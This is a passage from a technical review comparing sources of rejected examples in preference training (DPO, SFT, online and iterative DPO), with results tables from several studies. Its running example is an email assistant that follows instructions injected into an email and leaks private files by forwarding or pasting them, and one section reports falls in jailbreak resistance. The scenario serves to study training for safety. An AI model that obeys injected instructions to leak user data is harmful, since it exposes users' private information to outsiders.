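| Mode Length | Common | Little difference | Little difference |
| AlpacaFarm | Not controlled | Better | Better |
| UltraFeedback | Not controlled | Not tested | Better |

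The two techniques also worked well together. Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses from the current model, ranked them with a reward model and applied DPO to the resulting pairs. In Min Length and Skew Length, this combination learned faster and ended with better results than DPO on fixed data or reinforcement learning on fresh samples. In Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally. Reusing samples didn't always hurt performance. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores samples from which the policy has moved too far, did as well with eight updates per sample as with one.

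Their mathematical analysis makes the same simplification as the four-action example, in which each option has its own logit. Let $p$ be the current policy and $q$ the ideal one. They show that reinforcement learning on fresh samples minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. One step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of option $x$ by

$$\eta\, p(x)\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

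plus a constant that is the same for every option. The factor $p(x)$ means that options the policy rarely takes hardly move. Suppose the ideal email assistant writes the summary with probability 0.90, pastes the file with probability 0.01 and makes the forwarding call with probability 0.0001. With $\eta = 1$, the first step moves the logit of the own error by −1.17 and that of the foreign error by −0.0002. DPO on a pair with the foreign error would push that error's logit down as hard as it pushes the safe one up.

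SFT on good responses minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which instead moves each logit by $\eta(q(x) - p(x))$. In the same example, this lowers the logit of the agent's own error by 0.59, about half as much. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh samples and negative gradients both help because they move probability quickly towards a few good responses instead of spreading it over all of them.

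Their experiments address the choice of rejected source less directly than their title suggests. The freshness tests compared fresh samples with older samples from the same model, not with another model's failures or scripted ones. Drawing fresh pairs also changed both the chosen and rejected responses. The results support refreshing the data, especially when good behaviour is still rare, but they do not isolate the effect of rejecting the model's own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect later the same year by testing separate weights.

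Tajwar and colleagues also offered no statistical guarantee that fresh samples help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) supplied one for models whose logits are weighted sums of features that different responses can share. The analysis centers on coverage, which measures how well the samples vary along the features that matter for the ideal policy. With large enough batches, each round of on-policy DPO moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next samples have better coverage and are more informative.

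The number of samples on-policy DPO needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For any method restricted to samples from the starting policy, the number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

Under the same theory, if the fixed data came from a different model, that model's coverage determines how many samples are needed, and it could be better than the agent's. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme that developers can work out before training, and prove that learning with it converges in two rounds. Carefully chosen off-policy data can therefore do much of what fresh sampling does. But in this analysis both responses come from the same source, so there is no separate result for the rejected one.

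### When foreign mistakes teach a general rule

One objection to both arguments is that a model can learn a general rule from mistakes it would never make, just as a person can understand why a colleague was wrong to leak a file without ever having leaked one.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Both answers had fewer headings than the model usually wrote, but its average rose to 81.1. SFT on the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4. Reversing the DPO preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the model had learned from the difference between the two answers in each pair.

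Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general chat training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks matched that of Tülu 3, a leading open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models. They did not compare these pairs with pairs that rejected the 8-billion-parameter model's own failures, so pairs from other models may work well without being the best choice.

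The four-action example rules out this kind of learning by assumption, because each action has its own logit. With the shared features that Kim and colleagues use, an update on one pair changes the logit of every action $a$ by an amount proportional to

$$\phi(a) \cdot \left(\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)\right),$$

where $\phi$ is an action's vector of features. Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the two errors share no features with the safe action. Lowering the foreign error's logit by 1 then lowers the own error's logit by the similarity of the two errors, $\phi(\text{own}) \cdot \phi(\text{foreign})$. If the similarity is 0, the own error ends at 0.40, as before. If it is 0.5, the own error ends at 0.28. If it is 1, the own error ends at 0.19, exactly as if the developers had rejected it directly.

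The case for rejecting the agent's own mistakes is therefore strongest when errors from other sources are both unlikely for the agent and unlike its own. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) may contain an example from medical exam questions, where the rejected answers were wrong options picked at random. With DPO, two of the stronger models scored 8 and 14 points below their SFT versions, while a weaker model scored 64% with DPO and 57% with SFT. The paper attributes this to capable models learning little from arbitrary wrong answers, which are still of some use to a model with more uncertainty. That fits the argument from probability, but no run used more tempting wrong answers to confirm it, and the training loss of both stronger models was erratic.

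The case for rejecting the agent's own mistakes is weaker when scripted errors are wrong for the same reason as the agent's own. The scripted forwarding call and the pasted file both send private information to an outsider because of instructions in an email. If training makes that shared behaviour less likely, the script also teaches the assistant not to paste files. But the two sides of a scripted pair may also differ in which tool they call, and DPO can separate them just as well by penalising the forwarding tool. The assistant would then keep pasting files and might refuse to forward messages when a user asks. Developers can make the intended rule easier to learn by including leaks through several tools alongside legitimate uses of the same tools. A model can also learn the right feature far too strongly, as did the one with 81 headings, which turned nearly every word into a heading.

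The case also weakens when models make the same mistakes, because the agent is then likely to make the mistakes found in another model's trajectories. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both answer wrongly, and agreement is higher between related models and between accurate ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

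Those figures probably overstate how often agents' mistakes coincide. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, some of them written to be tempting, whereas an agent can go wrong at any step and in many ways. Two assistants could both obey the injected instruction but leak different files through different tools. Another model's failure is most likely to match the agent's own in the decision, such as obeying the email, and least likely to match in the exact sequence of calls, whose probability DPO lowers.

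## The case that the chosen trajectory matters more

Some researchers think that how good an agent becomes depends largely on the chosen trajectory. They think the source of the rejected trajectory matters little, and that almost any clearly worse one will do. Pan and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view, using a formula for the policy that DPO would reach if training ran to completion and experiments on chat models.

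### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

Fix one state, and suppose that the chosen action comes from a distribution $w$ and the rejected action, independently, from a distribution $l$. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, the data then contain $a$ chosen over $b$ with frequency $w(a)\,l(b)$, and $b$ chosen over $a$ with frequency $w(b)\,l(a)$. The loss on these pairs depends only on the margin $m$ of $a$ over $b$. It is lowest when $\sigma(m)$, the predicted probability that $a$ wins, equals the share of these pairs in which $a$ does win:

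$$\sigma(m) = \frac{w(a)\,l(b)}{w(a)\,l(b) + w(b)\,l(a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{w(a)}{l(a)} - \log\frac{w(b)}{l(b)}.$$

A policy can meet this condition for all actions at once by giving each one an implicit reward of $\log(w/l)$ plus a constant. The implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \left(\frac{w(a)}{l(a)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a).$$

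Pan and colleagues prove the same result by a longer route. It holds whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected actions come from the reference policy, $l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum is $w$. SFT on the chosen actions has the same optimum, so in this case the rejected actions do not change it.

Suppose the email assistant's reference policy writes the summary with probability 0.30, pastes a private file into a reply with probability 0.69 (its own error) and makes a scripted forwarding call with probability 0.01 (the foreign error). The chosen actions are mostly good, with $w = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$ in the same order. The table shows the optimum at $\beta = 1$ and the average direction of the first update for several sources of rejected actions. Every pair starts with the same weight, so DPO moves each action's logit in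 proportion to $w - l$, while SFT moves it in proportion to $w - \pi$.

| Source of the rejected actions | $l$ | First update to the logits | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | None | +0.60, −0.64, +0.04 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Everything the assistant does | 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | +0.60, −0.64, +0.04 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Another model | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | +0.85, 0.00, −0.85 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 |
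| Only the assistant's failures | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 | +0.90, −0.94, +0.04 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

The example partly supports Pan and colleagues. The probability of a safe summary is almost the same whether training rejects another model's actions (0.89) or the assistant's own (0.90). But the remaining errors differ. When training rejects the other model's actions, the assistant pastes files about twice as often and almost never forwards them.

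Pan and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the last row. They draw the rejected actions from everything the policy does, including good actions, whereas developers who train agents usually reject only failures. The summary then never appears on the rejected side, so its ratio $w/l$ is infinite and further training keeps moving probability towards it. The equivalence with SFT therefore holds only when the rejected actions are unfiltered samples from the agent itself.

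### What the formula leaves out

Developers usually set $\beta$ well below 1. Pan and colleagues used 0.1, which raises every ratio to the tenth power. This makes the optimum much more concentrated than $w$, sometimes on an unintended action. In the example, the summary is three times as common among the chosen actions as under the reference policy, but the forwarding call is five times as common. If the rejected actions come from the reference policy, the optimum forwards files with probability 0.85 and writes the summary with probability 0.15. If they come from the other model, it almost always writes the summary, because forwarding calls are far more common among the rejected actions than among the chosen ones.

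One good reason to care about the chosen side is that a few bad chosen actions can do great damage if the agent rarely samples those actions itself, because they are then rarely rejected. Resampling the rejected actions limits the damage, since the average update shrinks as the policy approaches $w$.

Real pairs are not independent draws either. If the chosen and rejected actions were drawn independently, with the rejected ones from the reference policy, about 30% of pairs would contain the same action twice, and 3% would have an error as the chosen action and the summary as the rejected one. Developers discard most such pairs. Suppose that in every remaining pair the summary is chosen and the scripted forwarding call is rejected. The ratio for the pasted file is then 0/0, so the formula does not determine its probability. A policy that never forwards files but still pastes them in 70% of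 attempts can bring the loss as close to zero as one that is always safe. Pan and colleagues prove a related result, that the loss gives no direct signal about an output that is in none of the pairs. They focus on good outputs missing from the data, but the same is true of missing errors.

Finally, training stops long before the optimum. Pan and colleagues made two passes over their data with a small learning rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, treats the number of pairs as a setting to tune, because performance peaked and then fell as DPO continued. The first update may therefore be a better guide than the optimum, and the source of the rejected actions makes a considerable difference to it. One step of size 1 along the directions in the table lowers the probability of pasting a file from 0.69 to 0.40 when the rejected actions are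 all the assistant's actions, to 0.49 when they come from the other model, and to 0.27 when they are only the assistant's failures.

### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open chat model that had not yet had preference training. They took prompts from two public datasets, about 4,600 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,600 from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they collected five answers from the datasets and Mistral models, which a reward model then ranked. They then kept one answer in each preference pair fixed and varied the other.

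The table gives the UltraFeedback results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. The model scored 12.7% before this training.

| Rank of the answer that varied | Rejected, with the best answer chosen | Chosen, with the worst answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
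| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | Not applicable | 36.5% |

Varying the chosen answer changed the result by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the rejected answer, even though the rejected answers varied more in quality. Their average reward score ranged over 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen answers. The pattern was much weaker in mathematics, where all seven models scored between 78.6% and 80.8% on GSM8K, a set of school problems.

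Improving the chosen answer also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised the score by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

This is strong evidence that, for chat, developers should work on getting good chosen answers before looking for worse rejected ones. But the experiments varied the quality of the rejected answers, not how likely the trained model was to produce them, so they provide little evidence about the argument from probability. Agents may well follow a similar pattern, since the source of the chosen action also had the larger effect in Li and colleagues' comparison.

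### Rejecting whatever the model currently writes

Pan and colleagues did try the model's own answers in another experiment. They kept the best answer on the chosen side and drew the rejected answer from the current policy throughout training. Their theory predicts that this version of online DPO should behave almost like SFT. When the margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average gradient is roughly

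$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

The rejected answers almost disappear from this expression. Lowering the log-probability of samples drawn from the policy itself has no effect on average, because the gradients from different samples cancel out. This leaves SFT on the chosen answers and a weak pull towards the reference policy.

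The results closely matched the prediction. They also allow a more direct comparison of sources for the rejected answers, because one earlier run paired the same chosen answers with the worst collected answers. All three rows below use the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
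| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, current model's answers rejected | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst collected answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Rejecting the worst collected answers gave better results than rejecting the current model's answers on four of the five benchmarks. That counts against the idea that on-policy rejections are always better, but it is not a fair test of rejecting the model's own mistakes, because some of the current model's answers were good and training made those less likely too. A fairer test would have rejected only the model's own bad answers.

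Pan and colleagues also mixed some of the model's own answers into the fixed data. With high-quality chosen answers, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. With lower-quality chosen answers, the same replacements raised the score from 25.8% to only 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. They conclude that on-policy data increases the benefit of good chosen answers but cannot make up for poor ones.

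The mixing procedure sampled eight answers from the SFT model for each selected prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. If that answer beat the existing chosen answer, it became the new chosen answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it became the rejected answer. The gain could therefore have come from better chosen answers, more difficult rejected ones, or both.

### Pairs written entirely by other models

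DPO can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen answers makes it worse, which suggests that DPO doesn't learn only from the chosen side. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback after removing all answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

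In another test, the chosen answers were Llama-3.1-8B's own and the rejected answers came from its 3-billion-parameter sibling. The chosen answers could not teach the model anything it did not already do, and SFT on them lowered its average to 62.7. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 64.3, while DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2. The improvement was small, but it must have come from the contrast with the smaller model's answers.

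Pan and colleagues' formula predicts this kind of result, even though they argue that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve. Suppose the email assistant acts safely 80% of the time. The chosen actions come from a weaker agent that is safe 70% of the time, and the rejected ones from an agent that is safe 60% of the time. SFT would pull the assistant down towards 70%. The DPO optimum instead multiplies the odds of a safe action, which start at 4 to 1, by

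$$\left(\frac{0.7/0.6}{0.3/0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 1.56^{1/\beta}.$$

The assistant ends up safe 86% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. The chosen distribution is the exact target only when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected trajectories come from the reference policy.

Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier that learns from two teachers less accurate than itself. The average update follows the difference between the teachers' parameters, which points partly towards the correct parameters whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate. The rest of the difference is error, but with many dimensions it is unlikely to align with the student's errors. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

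They also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and used them to train the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the trained model's own, better ones added little. The benchmarks probably explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues, who found that the quality of the chosen answers had a large effect on AlpacaEval but made little difference to mathematics scores.

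Choosing a better answer than the rejected one did not always improve the model. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. All these answers were probably better than its own, so the rejected ones contained behaviour it should have learned.

*Olmo 3* extends the approach to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. In each preference pair, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the score went from 58.8 to 52.8 with SFT and to 66.3 with DPO.

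The rejected answers in that project also mattered because they provided contrast. When the developers updated an older method that used a GPT model to pick the better of several answers, the new pairs brought no improvement. The developers suspected that the models now supplying answers were all too good to provide much contrast. Once they made sure that some answers came from weak models and always rejected the worst one, the new pairs clearly outperformed the older dataset. Pan and colleagues would accept the need for some minimum contrast, since their formula also gives no signal when the two distributions are the same.

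Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, instead kept the source of rejected solutions the same. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, taking every rejected solution from the small model s1-3B and the chosen solutions from progressively stronger models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores in science and programming, which the training did not cover, rose steadily. A stronger source of chosen trajectories may therefore matter most when an agent has to work outside its training tasks.

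Lee and colleagues also tested whether correct answers explain the improvement. They took one model's solutions to 3,500 problems and trained on all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected examples. The starting model scored about 71.1% in mathematics, and the four trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even training a model to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones helped slightly, and learning to prefer correct answers cannot explain that gain. In science, rejecting incorrect solutions gave scores about half a point higher than rejecting correct ones, whether the chosen solutions were correct or incorrect. This is weak evidence that the rejected solutions have an effect independent of the chosen ones.

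### Tool use and safety

The Olmo developers also trained a conversational version that can call tools. For its preference data, they combined the Qwen pairs with the improved GPT-judged pairs. The table shows its scores before and after DPO. In SimpleQA, the model answered factual questions with web search, and in LitQA2 it answered questions about scientific papers with a literature search tool. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

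| Benchmark | 7B, before → after | 32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| SimpleQA | 74.2 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 85.3 |
| LitQA2 | 38.0 → 43.3 | 47.6 → 53.3 |
| BFCL | 48.9 → 49.6 | 57.0 → 58.6 |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

The SFT data included about 228,000 tool-use examples, but the DPO data had no dedicated set of them. So the agents got better at tasks with tools even though preference training gave them little or no direct practice in rejecting bad tool calls. The improvements were largest where the model had to find and interpret information, and very small on BFCL, where it had to make the correct tool call. LitQA2 had only 75 questions, so a gain of five points means about four more correct answers.

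For the email assistant, these results are encouraging about summaries but much less so about forwarded files. Better general ability doesn't always bring better security, and training a model to prefer a more capable model's answers can even make it less secure. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to those of the 1.5B model, its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. They suggest this happened because the 3B model was itself easier to jailbreak, with 57.6% resistance compared with 71.1% for the 1.5B model.

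That can be only part of the explanation. Training the Tülu model to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to Llama 3.2 1B's lowered its resistance to 82.0%, even though the 3B model was more resistant than the 1B model. The standard Tülu preference data lowered it to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause was the prompts that all these datasets shared, which may have given the models few useful contrasts on safety. In any case, a chosen trajectory that is better on average may still be worse in ways that matter for safety.

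### When the two sides have different habits

Wang and colleagues' models learned the style of their sources instead of safety, and pairs that always come from the same two models carry a similar risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points, identifies the chosen answer. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a guess based on it alone is right with probability

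$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose a script writes all the rejected trajectories for the email assistant and always addresses the outside recipient in the same format, while only 20% of the chosen trajectories use that format. A model can then identify the chosen trajectory 90% of the time from the format alone, and collecting more pairs from the same sources does not help.

Curci and colleagues trained six chat models on the same prompts with different pairs. Data from many models, ranked by a judge, improved the average score of all six. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of the models worse, and the other three either stayed the same or improved much less than they did with the mixed data. Yet during training, the models distinguished chosen from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately on the Qwen3 pairs than on the mixed data. On one set of answers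 to mathematics problems, a simple classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected answers perfectly using only formatting, without length.

They then drew the answers from nine models without using a judge to rank individual answers. The gain rose from 0.55 points with the average fixed pair to 1.45 for one model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, while a fourth showed no benefit. All four still did much worse than with judged data. Variety among the sources helps, but these experiments changed it for the chosen and rejected answers at the same time.

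The same formula applies to the pairs that Wang and colleagues tested, in which an expert's answers were chosen and the model's own were rejected. Developers who want a better chosen side therefore have to weigh an expert's better actions against the shortcuts that the expert's style provides. Some shortcuts remain even when both sides come from the agent. For example, its failed trajectories may be longer, and DPO could then teach it to stop early.

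## The case that the best source changes during training

Some researchers argue that developers should switch the source of preference pairs during training. In their view, a model needs to learn from other models' answers while it rarely produces good ones itself, and gains more from comparing its own answers once it produces good ones often. Their evidence comes from chat models trained in several rounds.

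### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is a version of online DPO that collects new preference pairs once per training round instead of at every update. In each round, developers sample responses from the latest policy, pair the best with the worst according to a judge, and train on those pairs. The trained policy then becomes the reference for the next round.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran two such rounds on two chat models already trained once with DPO, Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B. They drew 16 responses per prompt and ranked them by the model's own implicit reward, minus a penalty for length. They also mixed in some of the original pairs, which other models had written. On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%, and Llama rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%. With only the original pairs, Llama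 reached 21.0% after two rounds, while Zephyr fell to 5.0%. Resetting the reference between rounds did not prevent the fall. However, both models had already trained on those pairs, so repetition may have done as much damage as the fact that other models wrote them.

Kim and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a summarisation model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained one version for five passes over pairs sampled before training, and another for five rounds with new pairs sampled before each round. With fixed pairs, scores fell after the first pass, while the version with new pairs kept improving. In a chat experiment, three rounds of new pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over fixed pairs raised it to 41.3%. The fixed pairs gave slightly better results on TruthfulQA and on a set of science questions.

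### What new samples correct

Sampling new responses after each round removes rejected responses that the model no longer gives from the training data. Suppose the email assistant forwards files in 20% of attempts and pastes a file into its reply in 10%. The first round cuts forwarding to 0.1% but doesn't change pasting. Forwarding then falls from two thirds of the errors in the first batch to 1% in the second, so the second round mostly trains against pasting. If the developers kept the old pairs and reset the reference, every margin would return to zero, and DPO would again train against an action that has almost disappeared.

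Drawing new samples does not correct wrong labels. When Chen and colleagues checked 500 pairs, the implicit reward's ranking matched GPT-4o's in only 69.8% of them. Before they added a length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs writes longer answers, and the next round selects the longest of those.

Resetting the reference compounds this kind of error. Suppose the judge reads only the assistant's reply and prefers one with a pasted file 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. If each round of DPO runs to completion with $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the odds of pasting, relative to the reference, by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. An assistant that initially pastes files in 20% of attempts would reach 27% after one round and 46% after three. If the developers kept the original reference throughout, the rate would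 stay at 27%.

Kim and colleagues advise keeping the original reference because they show that repeatedly resetting it pushes the policy towards the single highest-rewarded response instead of the intended distribution, even when the labels are correct. Their experimental evidence comes from REBEL, a related method that fits differences in reward. With resets, its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell slightly to 42.9% by the fifth.

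Resampling also cannot supply good answers that the model almost never gives. If the assistant acts safely with probability $p$, two samples contain one safe and one unsafe attempt with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, but only 2% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The assistant therefore produces few useful pairs early in training, when safe attempts are rare, and late in training, when unsafe attempts are rare. Drawing 16 samples raises the chance of getting both kinds from 2% to about 15%. Another model or a person can write the missing safe or unsafe attempt directly.

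A judge that only ranks responses hides the problem because it picks a winner even when both attempts are bad. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being safe ($p = 0.01$), 98% of the pairs would teach the assistant to prefer one unsafe attempt to another.

Kim and colleagues' theory has the same limit, because a weak starting policy may need an enormous batch before the rapid improvement begins. Under a further assumption about how coverage improves, the theory supports a large first batch, smaller middle batches, and a large final batch for precision.

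### When a model's own pairs helped or hurt

The most detailed case for switching sources is in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. The researchers trained each model for two rounds, using one of two data sources in each round, and tried all four sequences. One source was pairs of answers by other models, taken from UltraFeedback, and the other was pairs of answers freshly sampled from the model itself. A small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds of pairs.

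Of the three starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr 7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only had SFT. The table shows how many points one round added to each model's AlpacaEval 2 score. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the model's own answers above the other models' answers before that round.

| Model and earlier training | Score before the round | Gain from other models' pairs | Gain from its own pairs | Own answers preferred |
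|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no earlier round | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Llama-3, after other models' pairs | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| Llama-3, after its own pairs | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr, no earlier round | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Zephyr, after other models' pairs | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr, after its own pairs | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2, no earlier round | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
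| Phi-2, after other models' pairs | 6.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Phi-2, after its own pairs | 4.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

Zephyr provides the main evidence for a switch. It scored 33.3% after training on other models' pairs and then its own, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Two rounds of its own pairs gave 19.2%, and two rounds of other models' pairs gave 23.8%. Llama-3 always did better with its own pairs and Phi-2 always did better with other models' pairs, so the best source didn't change for either. Phi-2's differences are also small. If each of the benchmark's 805 questions counted as a plain win or loss, a score of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

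Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with other models' pairs than with their own from every starting point. In Pythia's first round, though, both sources lowered its score, from 1.8% to 1.3% with other models' pairs and to 1.0% with its own.

One explanation for the pattern divides training into two stages. In the "preference injection stage", the model has learned too little about what the judge rewards to find good answers by sampling, so it needs diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning stage", it can already produce good answers, and the quality of the examples matters more.

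Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when good responses were rare. They compared fresh samples with older samples from the same model, and in their tests the model could still produce good responses. Their result seems to contradict the finding above, but both can hold if fresh samples are better than older ones whenever the model sometimes succeeds, and other models' answers are better than either when it almost never does.

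### A test for the stage

To find out which stage a model is in, the researchers take 2,000 prompts, each with two answers from the model and two from the other models. PairRM makes the four possible comparisons between the two sources. If the model's own answers win more than half of all the comparisons, the test recommends training on its own pairs. Otherwise it recommends the other models' pairs. The whole procedure costs about 3% as much as one pass of DPO training. (One caption in the paper defines the score as the other models' share of wins, but that would contradict both the algorithm and the results.)

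The test picked the better source in eight of the nine rows above and in all six cases with Qwen and Pythia. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. PairRM preferred Zephyr's answers 58% of the time, yet other models' pairs helped more. The researchers attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of length-corrected comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. If so, the test failed partly because PairRM's judgments were inaccurate, but the GPT-4 comparison was also harder, because it set Zephyr's answers against the better answer in each of the other pairs.

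The test also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, a preference method with a different loss. After a round of training on other models' pairs, Llama-3 won 66% of the comparisons, which indicated that Llama-3's own pairs should be used next. Training on them lowered its score from 28.9% to 12.7%.

In theory, the test compares how closely the model and the other sources approximate an ideal distribution, in which better answers are more probable. To make the distance to this distribution measurable, the researchers assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other's. The distance then reduces to a win rate. The assumption held in 84% to 97% of comparisons for the models they trained, but they could not check it for the mixture of models behind UltraFeedback.

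A win rate measures which source writes better answers, so the test doesn't measure diversity. Its success suggests that the best source to train on is whichever one currently writes better answers, which is a simpler rule than the two-stage account. That would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answer matters most.

### Diversity, quality and provenance

The researchers tried to show that the diversity and quality of the pairs, not their source, explain Zephyr's results. They built a third set of pairs by sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same prompts and judge. These pairs are also off-policy for Zephyr, but by the researchers' measures they are less diverse and better written than the UltraFeedback pairs.

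| Pairs used for the round | Gain for Zephyr with no earlier round | Gain for Zephyr after other models' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (many models) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3's answers | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own answers | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The experiment does show that being off-policy is not what made the UltraFeedback pairs useful at first, because Llama-3's pairs were also off-policy and helped no more than Zephyr's own.

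Llama-3's pairs differ from the UltraFeedback pairs in both diversity and quality, and they also come from one model instead of many, so the comparison does not separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. Lower diversity could explain the smaller gain in the first column, and higher quality could explain the larger gain in the second, but any other difference between the two sets could also explain these results. A proper test would need four sets of off-policy pairs, one for each combination of high or low diversity and high or low quality.

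The measure of diversity is also doubtful. For each pair, the researchers subtract the log-probability of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one, then average over all pairs. A difference of +50 in one pair cancels one of −50 in another, so the average can be near zero even when the answers differ. Longer answers also have lower log-probabilities, so pairs of unequal length can look diverse when their content is similar.

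Provenance might still explain why Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama-3's by four points in the second column, but so might quality. PairRM, which labelled the pairs, preferred Zephyr's answers to the UltraFeedback ones 66% of the time at that point, compared with 62% for Llama-3's, so Zephyr's were probably at least as good by that measure.

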